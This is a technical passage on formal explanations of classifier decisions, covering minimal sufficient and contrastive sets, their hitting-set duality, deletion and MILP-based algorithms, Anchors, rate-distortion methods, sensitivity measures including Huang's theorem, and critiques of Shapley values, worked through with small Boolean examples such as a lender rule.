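A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any input is removed. A contrastive set is a set of inputs that can change the decision, but no longer can if any input is removed from the set. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, point out that sufficiency and the ability to change the decision are both monotone, meaning that adding inputs to a set never removes either property. This makes minimality easy to check, because a set that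 stops being sufficient when any one input is removed cannot be sufficient after several are removed.

Minimal sufficient sets have several names. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "abductive explanations" and lists "prime implicant explanations" and "sufficient reasons" as alternatives. The term "prime implicant" comes from logic. An implicant of a formula is a combination of values that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if removing any of those values would lose the guarantee.

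For the approved applicant (1, 1, 0), the minimal sufficient sets are {x3} and {x1, x2}, and the contrastive sets are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

### Each list determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa.

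The proof relies on the fact that S is sufficient exactly when the remaining inputs, N∖S, cannot change the decision. Both conditions mean that no allowed x agrees with v on S and gets a different decision.

If a sufficient set S missed some contrastive set C, then C would lie within N∖S, so changing the inputs in C could change the decision while S stayed fixed, which contradicts the sufficiency of S. If S is not sufficient, then changing the inputs in N∖S can change the decision, so N∖S contains a contrastive set, which S misses. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

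Conversely, by the same argument, a set C can change the decision exactly when it contains at least one input from every minimal sufficient set. If C missed one of these sets, that set would stay fixed and guarantee the decision. If C cannot change the decision, the remaining inputs, N∖C, are sufficient and so contain a minimal sufficient set that C misses.

For the applicant (1, 1, 0), the contrastive sets are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. A set that hits both must contain either x3 or both x1 and x2, so the minimal sufficient sets are {x3} and {x1, x2}. A set that hits both of these must contain x3 and either x1 or x2, which gives the contrastive sets again.

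Ignatiev and colleagues took a different approach, based on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. They treat the applicant's three values and the statement "the decision is a refusal" as a contradictory set of claims. A minimal sufficient set is a minimal group of values that preserves the contradiction, and a contrastive set is a minimal group whose removal resolves it. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extends the duality between these sets to cases where some input values are unknown.

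The duality explains why the search found no sensitive inputs for this applicant. A sensitive input is a contrastive set with one member, and such a set can hit every minimal sufficient set only if its member belongs to all of them. The sensitive inputs are therefore the ones that all the minimal sufficient sets share. This applicant's minimal sufficient sets, {x3} and {x1, x2}, share nothing. The applicant (1, 1, 1) has only one minimal sufficient set, {x1, x2}, so that decision is sensitive to both x1 and x2. For the refused applicant (0, 0, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, which share x3. The contrastive sets are {x3} and {x1, x2}, so this applicant could get a loan either by paying off the debt or by acquiring both an income and collateral.

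An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this is equivalent to belonging to at least one contrastive set. Removing an input from a minimal hitting set leaves some contrastive set unhit, and that contrastive set must contain the input. All three inputs are relevant for (1, 1, 0), although none is sensitive.

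When there are more than two classes, a contrastive set shows how to leave the current class, but not how to reach a particular other one. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the duality covers only leaving the current class. A patient who wants to know what would move them from "high risk" to "low risk" needs a separate search, because the contrastive sets may lead only to "medium risk".

They also used the duality to list every minimal sufficient set for every case in six datasets, with classifiers made of many small decision trees. The average number per case ranged from about 2 on one lending dataset to 59 on a dataset of German credit applicants. A program that returns only one set for a German applicant therefore leaves out, on average, dozens of equally valid sets.

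In another experiment, the classifier had to tell real handwritten digits from ones produced by a generative network. For one real 6, most of the single-pixel contrastive sets were near the edge of the image. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, which real digits rarely have, so changing one edge pixel was enough to reverse the decision. Many pixels in the middle appeared only in contrastive sets of two. SHAP highlighted pixels in both areas, but its scores did not show that the middle ones worked in pairs. Over 100 images, about 40% of the pixels with the largest SHAP scores also belonged to the smallest contrastive sets, compared with about 8% expected by chance. The two methods therefore pick up some of the same information but select mostly different pixels.

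### The deletion algorithm

Listing all the sets is often unnecessary or too slow. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find a single minimal sufficient set by a simple procedure:

1. Fix every input at its value in v.
2. Free the next input, in some chosen order.
3. Ask a solver whether any allowed values of the free inputs would change the decision. If not, leave the input free. If so, fix it again.
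4. After each input has had one turn, return the inputs that are still fixed.

The result depends on the order. For the applicant (1, 1, 0), two orders run as follows:

| Order | Input freed | Still fixed | Can the decision change? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | no | leave x1 free |
| | x2 | x3 = 0 | no | leave x2 free |
| | x3 | nothing | yes, at (0, 0, 1) | fix x3 again |
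| x3, x1, x2 | x3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | no | leave x3 free |
| | x1 | x2 = 1 | yes, at (0, 1, 1) | fix x1 again |
| | x2 | x1 = 1 | yes, at (1, 0, 1) | fix x2 again |

The first order returns {x3} and the second returns {x1, x2}. Of the six possible orders, the two that start with x3 return {x1, x2} and the other four return {x3}.

One pass is enough because of monotonicity. The algorithm fixes an input again when it finds that the decision could change with that input free. Later steps only free more inputs, so the decision could still change if that input were freed at the end.

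The difficult step is the third, since the free inputs may have far too many combinations to try one by one. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore translate the network into constraints for a mixed-integer linear programming solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a list of linear conditions, some of which involve whole numbers. Each ReLU gets two non-negative variables, one for its output and one for the amount by which its weighted sum falls below zero. A binary variable forces at least one of the two to be zero. For the lender's network this gives

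x1 + x2 − 1 = p − q

x3 − p = u − w

F = 1 − u

where p and u are the outputs of the inner and outer units, at least one of p and q is zero, and at least one of u and w is zero.

To test whether {x3} is sufficient, the solver sets x3 = 0 and looks for a solution with F = 0. That requires u = 1, and the second equation then gives w = 1 + p. The constraints forbid u and w from both being positive, so no solution exists, and the lender approves every applicant without a debt. If the solver fixes only x2 = 1, it can find x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, with p = q = w = 0 and u = 1. This is the refused applicant (0, 1, 1), a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network.

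The guarantee covers exactly the values that the constraints allow. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) uses the same algorithm but lets each input take any real value in an interval. It divides the intervals into parts to speed up the search on some deeper networks. Any set that is sufficient under this looser rule is also sufficient when the inputs are bits. The reverse isn't always true, because the network may behave differently at 0.5 than at 0 or 1. Treating bits as real numbers may therefore give a larger set than necessary, with some inputs included only to rule out cases that can't occur.

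Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on small networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, trained on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 inputs. On average, a minimal sufficient set contained about 60% of the inputs. For one case in a dataset with 14 inputs, a single input was enough, but for some other cases every input was necessary. They suggest that dropping the other 40% of the inputs may help people interpret the decision. That may be true with nine inputs, but with 32, about 19 would remain, which is still a lot to take in.

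They also trained networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits and varied the order in which the algorithm tried the 784 pixels. When it worked from the top left to the bottom right, it freed most of the top of the image and kept the bottom. It kept different regions when it started with the pixels farthest from the centre or with the dark pixels. All of these sets are sufficient and minimal. The map from the first order could easily make a user think that the network ignores the top of the image, but the algorithm freed those pixels because it tried them first.

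In another test, four networks trained separately on the same congressional voting records gave different sets of three to five votes for the same Republican. Support therefore depends on the trained classifier and not on the data alone. An earlier method had found that a different kind of classifier, a Bayesian network, needed at least nine votes for this politician. Because the sets explain different classifiers, the comparison gives little evidence about which method explains better, although Ignatiev and colleagues call the shorter sets an impressive result.

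### Minimal or smallest

The deletion algorithm always returns a minimal set (also called subset-minimal), but not always a smallest one. For example, it can return {x1, x2} when {x3} alone would be enough.

Ignatiev and colleagues find a smallest set by using hitting sets. The algorithm keeps a list of sets that can change the decision and repeatedly proposes a smallest set that hits everything on the list. For (1, 1, 0), it could go like this:

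1. The list is empty, so the first proposal is to fix nothing. The solver finds a counterexample, such as (0, 1, 1), which differs from the applicant in x1 and x3. The algorithm adds {x1, x3} to the list.
2. Both {x1} and {x3} hit this set. Suppose the algorithm proposes {x1}. The solver finds (1, 0, 1), which differs in x2 and x3, and the algorithm adds {x2, x3}.
3. The only set with one member that hits both is {x3}. The solver finds no counterexample, so the algorithm returns it.

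Every sufficient set must contain at least one input from each set on the list. No set smaller than the final proposal does this, so no sufficient set can be smaller.

In the worst case, finding a smallest set takes exponentially many calls to the solver, whereas the deletion algorithm takes one call per input. The extra work often brought little benefit on the small networks. On the nine datasets where the search finished in time, the smallest sets contained about 53% of the inputs on average, compared with 58% for the sets found by deletion. A smallest set is easier to read but no more correct than the others, and a user who cares about a particular input, such as citizenship, may find a longer set that contains that input more useful.

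### Allowing a few exceptions

A single exception among billions of combinations is enough to make a set insufficient, which is one reason why sufficient sets can be large. Wäldchen and colleagues relax the requirement. For a chosen probability δ, a set S is δ-relevant if

P(κ(y) = κ(v) | yᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S) ≥ δ

where y is a random input. They make the values of y independent and equally likely. If every combination has a positive probability, as it does here, a 1-relevant set is the same as a sufficient set.

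For the applicant (1, 1, 0), these probabilities are the values v(S) used to calculate the Shapley values: 5/8 with nothing fixed, 3/4 with x1 or x2 fixed, and 1 with x3 fixed. At δ = 0.95, the smallest δ-relevant set is {x3}. At δ = 0.7, {x1} also qualifies, although an applicant with an income can still be refused. At δ = 0.6, the empty set is enough, so a low threshold can leave the user with no explanation.

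Shapley values use these probabilities to give each input a share, whereas methods based on δ-relevant sets look for a small group of inputs whose probability is high enough.

The answer here also depends on the distribution. In the earlier population, where income and collateral always occur together, fixing x1 preserves this applicant's decision with probability 1. The set {x1} is then 1-relevant but still not sufficient, because the lender would refuse someone with an income, no collateral and a debt if such a person applied.

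Monotonicity also fails. The applicant (1, 1, 1) gets a loan despite a debt. Fixing nothing preserves this decision with probability 5/8, but fixing x3 lowers the probability to 1/4. Suppose the deletion algorithm runs with δ = 0.6 and tries to free x1, x2 and x3 in that order. Freeing x1 gives a probability of 1/2, which is below δ, so the algorithm fixes x1 again. The same happens with x2. Freeing x3 gives a probability of 1, so x3 stays free. The algorithm returns {x1, x2}, although fixing either input alone gives 3/4 and fixing nothing gives 5/8, both above δ.

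Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, distinguish subset-minimal δ-relevant sets from locally minimal ones. A locally minimal set stops being δ-relevant if any single input is dropped, but may stay δ-relevant if several are dropped together. Locally minimal sets are much easier to compute for decision trees and some other simple classifiers, and in the paper's experiments they were usually subset-minimal as well.

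### Anchors

Exact probabilities are impractical to compute for most neural networks, but anyone who can run a classifier can estimate them by sampling. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method based on this idea, aLIME, later called Anchors. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies, such as "education no higher than high school". Its precision is the probability that the classifier gives the same decision to a random input that satisfies the rule. The method looks for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 1 − ε, and Ribeiro and colleagues usually set ε to 0.05. If each condition in the rule fixes one input at its value, this is the search for a smallest δ-relevant set with δ = 0.95.

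Anchors builds the rule greedily. Starting with no conditions, it estimates the precision of each condition it could add, adds the best one, and repeats this until the rule is precise enough. It uses a statistical bound to determine when it has enough samples to be fairly confident that one condition is better than the others. For the applicant (1, 1, 0), with uniformly random bits, the conditions on x1, x2 and x3 have precisions of 3/4, 3/4 and 1, so Anchors would choose x3 and stop, and would never report {x1, x2}.

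Greedy search has trouble when inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier has many inputs but outputs 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are equal. Fixing either one leaves the precision at 1/2, the same as fixing any irrelevant input, so precision gives no basis for choosing x1 or x2 first. Sampling also can't prove that a set of inputs is sufficient. If 1,000 random samples produce no exception, the 95% upper confidence bound on the exception rate is still about 0.3%.

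Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME on two tabular datasets, one about income and the other about hospital readmission. They simulated a user who applies explanations to new cases, and measured how many cases the explanations covered (coverage) and how often they predicted the classifier's decision correctly (precision). Anchors were more precise at every level of coverage. However, LIME does not specify where its linear model applies, so Ribeiro and colleagues had to choose a distance within which the simulated user would trust it. They also acknowledge that both classifiers behaved simply over much of the data, which suits short rules.

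Their examples are perhaps more persuasive. In one, they asked a network different questions about the same image. If the question contained "What", the network answered "banana" about 95% of the time, even when asked what the ground was made of. An anchor makes this fault obvious because it lets the user predict how the network will answer other questions. A high score for "What" would show only that the word influenced one answer.

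### The rate-distortion method

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, take an approach from data compression, where engineers trade the size of a compressed file against the error in the reconstruction. Here the "file" is the set S of inputs that keep their values. Random values replace the rest to give an input y, and the error is the expected distortion of the score f:

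D(S) = E[½ (f(v) − f(y))²]

The task is to find the smallest set S whose distortion is at most a given limit. When the score is always 0 or 1, as it is for the lender's network on bits, this is the same as looking for a δ-relevant set. If S preserves the decision with probability p, then D(S) = (1 − p)/2. For the input (1, 1, 0), the distortion is 3/16 with nothing fixed, 1/8 with x1 fixed, and 0 with x3 fixed.

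An image has too many sets of pixels to search, so Macdonald and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice with a weight sᵢ between 0 and 1 for each input. The altered input is a blend of the original and a random input n:

yᵢ = sᵢvᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ

They then use gradient descent to minimise D(s) + λ Σ sᵢ. The second term penalises large weights, so a larger λ leads to fewer highlighted inputs. The method uses gradients only to adjust the weights, and the final weights are the explanation.

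Suppose only x3 has a non-zero weight for the applicant (1, 1, 0). When n3 is 1, the blended value of x3 is 1 − s3, and the distortion averages (3/16)(1 − s3)². Adding the penalty λs3 and minimising gives s3 = 1 − 8λ/3, or 0.92 when λ is 0.03. The best weight is slightly below 1, even though x3 is a sufficient set, because raising it further would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the distortion. The calculation also evaluates the network at x3 = 0.08, a value no applicant can have. Because the weights are continuous, the result is again a list of scores, and the user has to choose a cutoff.

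Calculating D(s) exactly is also difficult for a large network, so Macdonald and colleagues approximate the values at each layer with a Gaussian distribution and pass its mean and variance to the next layer. One version ignores correlations within a layer, and the other keeps a simplified form of them.

Macdonald and colleagues tested both versions on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (99% accuracy) and one for colour photographs from the STL-10 dataset (93.5% accuracy). They compared them with sensitivity analysis, SmoothGrad, LRP, SHAP, LIME and two other methods. Each method ranked the pixels of 50 images per dataset. The researchers then started from random images, restored the original pixels in ranked order, and recorded how quickly the classifier's score returned to its original value. If a ranking starts with a set of pixels that nearly fixes the score, the score should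 return quickly.

On the digits, distortion fell fastest with the rate-distortion method. For an image of a 6, the method highlighted an area near the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. On the photographs, it had the lowest distortion when only a few pixels had been restored, but some other methods did better once more were restored. Macdonald and colleagues expected this, since the penalty on the weights favours short explanations and does little to rank the remaining pixels.

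The test measures the same distortion that their method minimises, which gives the method an advantage over sensitivity maps, which measure something else. The results are still useful to anyone who reads a sensitivity map as a map of support, because on both datasets the pixels ranked highest by sensitivity did less to restore the score than the same number of pixels chosen to restore it.

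## How far can sensitivity and support disagree?

Gradients describe only small changes, but discrete inputs allow a more thorough test of sensitivity. The test changes each input, one at a time, to every other value it may take and records whether the decision changes. It finds every sensitive input and no others, but it can still miss most or all of the support.

### What a one-at-a-time test finds

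An input is sensitive exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. This follows from the duality between minimal sufficient sets and contrastive sets. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove it without using contrastive sets in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*.

Let N∖{t} be the set of all inputs except t. If t is not sensitive, changing it alone cannot change the decision, so N∖{t} is sufficient. Removing inputs from N∖{t} for as long as the set stays sufficient leaves a minimal sufficient set that doesn't contain t. Conversely, suppose some minimal sufficient set doesn't contain t. Adding inputs to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so N∖{t} is sufficient too, and changing t alone cannot change the decision.

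Huang and colleagues call an input necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. In one of their examples, a classifier of four bits outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, if x1 and x4 are both 1, or if x3 and x4 are both 1. At (0, 1, 0, 0) it outputs 0, and the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x3} and {x1, x4}. Flipping x1 changes the output, so a test that flips one input at a time finds x1. While x1 is 0, the output is 1 only if x3 and x4 are both 1. Both are 0 here, so flipping just one of them has no effect and the test finds neither. It doesn't find x2 either, but x2 is in neither set and is irrelevant to this decision.

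A positive test result is therefore more informative than a negative one. A sensitive input belongs to every sufficient set, but an insensitive input may be either irrelevant or replaceable by other inputs.

The test finds the whole support exactly when the decision has only one minimal sufficient set. If there is only one, the sensitive inputs are its members. Conversely, if the sensitive inputs are sufficient, they are the only minimal sufficient set, because every such set contains them and, being minimal, can contain nothing else. This suggests that a user with a solver could start by finding the sensitive inputs and checking whether they are sufficient, which takes little computation. For the lender's rule, (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3, they are sufficient for six of the eight possible applicants. The exceptions are (0, 0, 1), where income and collateral can substitute for each other as grounds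 for refusal, and (1, 1, 0), where no input is sensitive.

### Three measures of a decision

Computer scientists who study Boolean functions, which take bits as inputs and return one bit, have long had measures for both sensitivity and support. Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov (2010), in *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture*, trace the first to work by Cook, Dwork and Reischuk on how quickly parallel computers can evaluate a function. For a function f and an input x:

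- The sensitivity s(f, x) is the number of bits that change the output when flipped alone.
- The block sensitivity bs(f, x) is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits, called blocks, such that flipping all the bits in any one block changes the output.
- The certificate complexity C(f, x) is the size of the smallest sufficient set, which this literature calls a certificate.

These numbers always satisfy s ≤ bs ≤ C. Each sensitive bit is a block of size one, and these blocks don't overlap, so bs is at least s. A certificate must contain a bit from every block whose flip changes the output, because otherwise flipping that block would change the output while the certificate stayed fixed. If the blocks don't overlap, these bits are all different, so the certificate has at least as many bits as there are blocks, and C is at least bs.

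The measures can also be defined using contrastive sets. The sensitivity is the number of contrastive sets with one member, and the block sensitivity is the largest number of contrastive sets of which no two overlap. The certificate complexity is the size of the smallest set of inputs that includes a member of every contrastive set. At (1, 1, 0), the lender's contrastive sets are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. Both have two members and contain x3, so s = 0, bs = 1 and C = 1. At (0, 0, 1), they are {x3} and {x1, x2}. Only the first has one member, and the two don't overlap, so s = 1, bs = 2 and C = 2.

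Four common functions show how far apart the measures can be at a single input. XOR outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd, and majority outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are 1. The table assumes that n is at least 3, and that n is odd for majority.

| Function of n bits | Input | s | bs | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | all zeros | n | n | n |
| OR | exactly one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | two or more ones | 0 | 1 | 1 |
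| AND | all ones | n | n | n |
| AND | two or more zeros | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | any | n | n | n |
| Majority | (n + 1)/2 ones | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |
| Majority | all ones | 0 | 1 | (n + 1)/2 |

With OR, a single 1 is enough to fix the output. If there are two, each can substitute for the other, so neither is sensitive: flipping either one alone leaves the output unchanged. AND behaves the same way with zeros and ones exchanged. XOR has no substitutes, since flipping any bit changes the output. Testing one bit at a time is therefore completely accurate for XOR, but it shows only that every bit matters.

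Majority works like a committee vote. If five members vote three to two, each of the three winning votes is decisive, and together they are the only minimal sufficient set. If the vote is unanimous, no single vote is decisive, and any three votes are enough. With an odd number n of voters, reversing a unanimous vote takes at least (n + 1)/2 flips. Two non-overlapping blocks would need n + 1 votes, more than the n available, so bs = 1. Any (n + 1)/2 of the votes guarantee the result and fewer do not, so C = (n + 1)/2. With 101 voters, s is 0 and C is 51. Since C grows with n while s stays at 0, the gap between them at a single input is unbounded.

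A negative result can also fail to distinguish an important input from an ignored one. Huang and colleagues consider a classifier that takes four bits, outputs the majority of the first three, and ignores the fourth. At (1, 1, 1, 1), flipping any one bit leaves the output at 1, so the test gives the same result for the ignored bit as for the three the classifier uses.

### Huang's sensitivity theorem

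There is a famous theorem that does limit the gap, but only for the function as a whole. Let s(f), bs(f) and C(f) be the largest values that the three measures take at any input. Nisan and Szegedy conjectured that bs(f) is never more than some fixed power of s(f). For almost thirty years the best known upper bounds were exponential, although the largest gap that anyone had found was only quadratic, as Ambainis and Prūsis (2014), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Certificate Complexity*, explain. The mathematician Hao Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, settled the question by proving that

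s(f) ≥ √deg(f).

Each function f can be written in exactly one way as a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1. The degree, deg(f), is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term of that polynomial. The lender's rule is 1 − x3 + x1x2x3, which has degree 3. The rule's largest sensitivity must therefore be at least √3, or about 1.7, and it is in fact 2.

The proof is remarkably short. Suppose first that f has n inputs and degree n.

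1. Apart from its sign, the coefficient of x1x2…xn is the difference between two counts: the inputs with an odd number of ones where f is 1, and the inputs with an even number of ones where f is 1. The coefficient is not zero, so f cannot agree with XOR on exactly half of all inputs. Let H be the larger of two groups, the inputs where f agrees with XOR and those where it disagrees.
2. Flipping one bit always changes XOR. If two members of H differ in one bit, f must therefore give them different outputs. An input in H has at least as many sensitive bits as it has neighbours in H, where neighbours are inputs that differ in one bit.
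3. Huang proves that any group containing more than half of the 2ⁿ inputs has a member with at least √n neighbours in the group.

For the third step, he builds a matrix A with one row and one column per input. It has 1 or −1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 everywhere else, with the signs chosen so that A² = nI, where I is the identity matrix. Half of the eigenvalues of A are √n and the other half are −√n. The eigenvectors for √n form a space of dimension 2ⁿ⁻¹, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs lie outside H, so some non-zero eigenvector is zero at all of them. Let m be the largest absolute value among its entries. At the input with that entry, √n × m is the absolute value of a sum of neighbouring entries with plus or minus signs. Only neighbours in H contribute, and none contributes more than m, so there are at least √n of them. (Huang uses a theorem of Cauchy here instead of counting dimensions.)

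If the degree d is less than n, we can choose a product of d variables that appears in the polynomial and set the other variables to 0. This leaves a function with d inputs and degree d, whose sensitivity is at most that of f.

The lender's rule agrees with XOR on five of the eight applicants: (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Within this group, (1, 1, 1) has two neighbours, (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), which differ from it in its sensitive inputs, x1 and x2 respectively.

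The theorem and an earlier result that bs(f) ≤ deg(f)² together give bs(f) ≤ s(f)⁴. Hatami and colleagues cite Nisan's proof that C(f) ≤ bs(f)², so C(f) ≤ s(f)⁸. A function with small sensitivity on every input therefore has a small certificate for every input.

This is little help to someone who wants to explain one decision, because s may be small at their input. For the majority of 101 bits, s(f) is 51, but s reaches this value only at inputs with 50 or 51 ones. The other inputs, about 84% of all possible inputs, have no sensitive bits, yet their smallest sufficient sets still contain 51 bits.

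### Do Shapley values track relevance?

Shapley values measure an input's effect alongside every set of other inputs, so they can detect substitutes that a one-at-a-time test misses. They do so for the applicant (1, 1, 0), where all three inputs are relevant and have positive values. However, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that even exact Shapley values can be seriously misleading about relevance.

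*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes four kinds of failure. To measure how common these are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four bits at all 16 inputs, treating unknown bits as random and independent. They report the share of functions with at least one failure. Dividing their counts by the 1,048,544 combinations of a function and an input gives the share of individual decisions affected.

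| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Individual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant input has a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant input has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero value and a relevant one has zero | 3.96% | 0.5% |

The difference between the columns matters because a user is interested in one decision at a time, and the ranking is wrong in about one decision in ten, not in most. Even so, that is a high rate for a method that many people use to rank inputs.

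Two bits are enough for an irrelevant input to have a non-zero value. Let f be x1 OR x2, and take the input (1, 0). The only minimal sufficient set is {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant. The expected output is 3/4 with nothing known, 1/2 with only x2 = 0 known, and 1 whenever x1 = 1 is known. The Shapley value of x2 is therefore

½ × (1/2 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −1/8.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that −1/8 correctly measures how x2 affects the expected output, which is different from identifying which inputs would have been enough to fix the output. If x1 is unknown, learning that x2 is 0 lowers the chance of an output of 1 from 3/4 to 1/2, an effect of −1/4. Once x1 is known, x2 has no effect. The Shapley value of −1/8 is the average of these two effects.

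Under the lender's rule, the applicant (1, 1, 1) gets a loan because of income and collateral, and the unpaid debt is irrelevant. The Shapley values are 7/24 each for income and collateral (x1 and x2) and −5/24 for debt (x3). The negative value would be misleading in a list of the grounds for approval, but it is informative in a description of the application, since the lender approved it despite the debt.

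The dispute thus depends on a premise stated in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), that if Shapley values correctly measure importance, they should be closely connected to the inputs in minimal sufficient sets. In support, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) cites Strumbelj and Kononenko's earlier claim that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets a value of zero. The claim is true if "no influence" means what Shapley's own condition requires, that the input makes no difference whichever set of other inputs it is added to. But an irrelevant input may still make a difference alongside sets that are not sufficient, as x2 does when x1 is unknown. A reader who takes "no influence on the prediction" to mean "irrelevant to this decision" will therefore wrongly expect every irrelevant input to get a value of zero.

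### Cancellation and misleading ranks

A Shapley value of zero is harder to defend for a relevant input. Huang and Marques-Silva use a function that outputs x1 if x3 is 0, and x2 if x3 is 1. At (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so all three inputs are relevant. However, the Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are 1/8, 3/8 and 0.

The value for x3 is zero because its effects cancel. If only x1 = 1 is known, the expected output is 3/4, and learning that x3 is 1 lowers it to 1/2 because the output now depends on the unknown x2. If only x2 = 1 is known, the expected output is again 3/4, but learning that x3 is 1 raises it to 1. These changes are equal and opposite and have equal weight, and x3 has no effect when neither or both of the other inputs are known. Zero is the correct average, but it gives the switch x3 the same value as an input that the function ignores.

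In another of their examples, an irrelevant input has the largest absolute Shapley value. An alarm has three sensors, where x1, x2 and x3 are 1 if the corresponding sensor works and x4 is 1 if the power is on. The alarm sounds if the power is on and exactly one sensor has failed, so it is silent at (1, 1, 1, 1). The only minimal sufficient set there is {x1, x2, x3}, because three working sensors keep the alarm silent whether or not it has power. So x4 is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 11/64, or about 0.17, while each sensor gets −23/192, or about −0.12.

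The sign of the value given to an input is not a reliable way to tell whether the input is irrelevant. The value for power is positive, so it makes an alarm more likely, and one possible answer is that nobody should read it as a reason for silence. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this answer because x4 plays no part in keeping the output at 0 and no contrastive set contains it. They also find that in 55.03% of the four-bit functions, an irrelevant input and a relevant one can have the same sign, and that in 11.65% the irrelevant one can also have the larger value.

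Still, the description of irrelevant inputs as absolutely unimportant is an overstatement. At (1, 1, 1, 1), a sensor failure would set off the alarm only because the power is on. Anyone responsible for the alarm would want to know this, but neither the minimal sufficient set nor the contrastive sets include the power.

These failures also occur in functions of more than a few bits. For any larger number of inputs, Huang and Marques-Silva construct a function in which an irrelevant input has a non-zero Shapley value. They take two different functions, g and h, such that h is 1 whenever g is 1, and add an input xₙ that selects g if it is 0 and h if it is 1. When xₙ is 1 and both g and h output 0, any set of the other inputs that fixes h at 0 also fixes g at 0, so xₙ is irrelevant. But learning that xₙ is 1 never lowers the expected output, and raises it when nothing else is known, so the Shapley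 value of xₙ is positive.

They have similar constructions for the other failures and conclude that the number of affected functions is significant. Their proven lower bounds are too weak to show that such functions are common. For an irrelevant input with a non-zero value, the bound is roughly the square root of the number of all functions of n bits, so the share it guarantees shrinks towards zero as n grows. With four bits it guarantees only 249 functions, although there are 65,320 by exhaustive count. In a follow-up paper, Huang and Marques-Silva found failures in decision trees and decision diagrams from practical use. A separate problem is that SHAP's estimated ranking almost never matched the exact one in the original experiments.

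This work has had a mixed reception. NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva encourage readers to consult the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

### Changing the game

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) narrowed this criticism by attributing the failures to the characteristic function, the rule that gives each set of known inputs a value. Shapley's formula can be kept if the characteristic function uses something other than the expected output.

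*The Explanation Game* (2025) models its replacement on the games that Shapley and Shubik used in 1954 to study voting power. In these games, a group of voters is worth 1 if it can win a vote and 0 if it cannot. The natural counterpart for a classifier gives a set of inputs the value 1 if the set is sufficient and 0 if it is not. If we reveal the inputs one at a time in random order, the Shapley value of an input is the probability that revealing it makes the set of known inputs sufficient.

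With this game, an input's value is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. Adding an input never turns a sufficient set into an insufficient one, so no contribution is negative. If an input belongs to a minimal sufficient set, revealing the other members first and then that input makes the known inputs sufficient, so its value is positive. Conversely, if revealing an input makes an insufficient set sufficient, the enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set. That minimal set must include the new input, because the earlier set was not sufficient.

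| Function and input | Minimal sufficient sets | Sensitive inputs | Shapley values, expected output | Shapley values, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 OR x2 at (1, 0) | {x1} | x1 | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 |
| Lender at (1, 1, 0) | {x3}, {x1, x2} | none | 1/12, 1/12, 5/24 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Lender at (1, 1, 1) | {x1, x2} | x1, x2 | 7/24, 7/24, −5/24 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Switch at (1, 1, 1) | {x1, x2}, {x2, x3} | x2 | 1/8, 3/8, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
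| Alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1) | {x1, x2, x3} | x1, x2, x3 | −23/192 for each sensor, 11/64 for power | 1/3 for each sensor, 0 for power |

The new values for the applicant (1, 1, 0) match the earlier values from the baseline (0, 0, 1). This is because the hardest test of a set for this applicant is to reverse every input outside it, and replacing those inputs with the baseline's values reverses them all.

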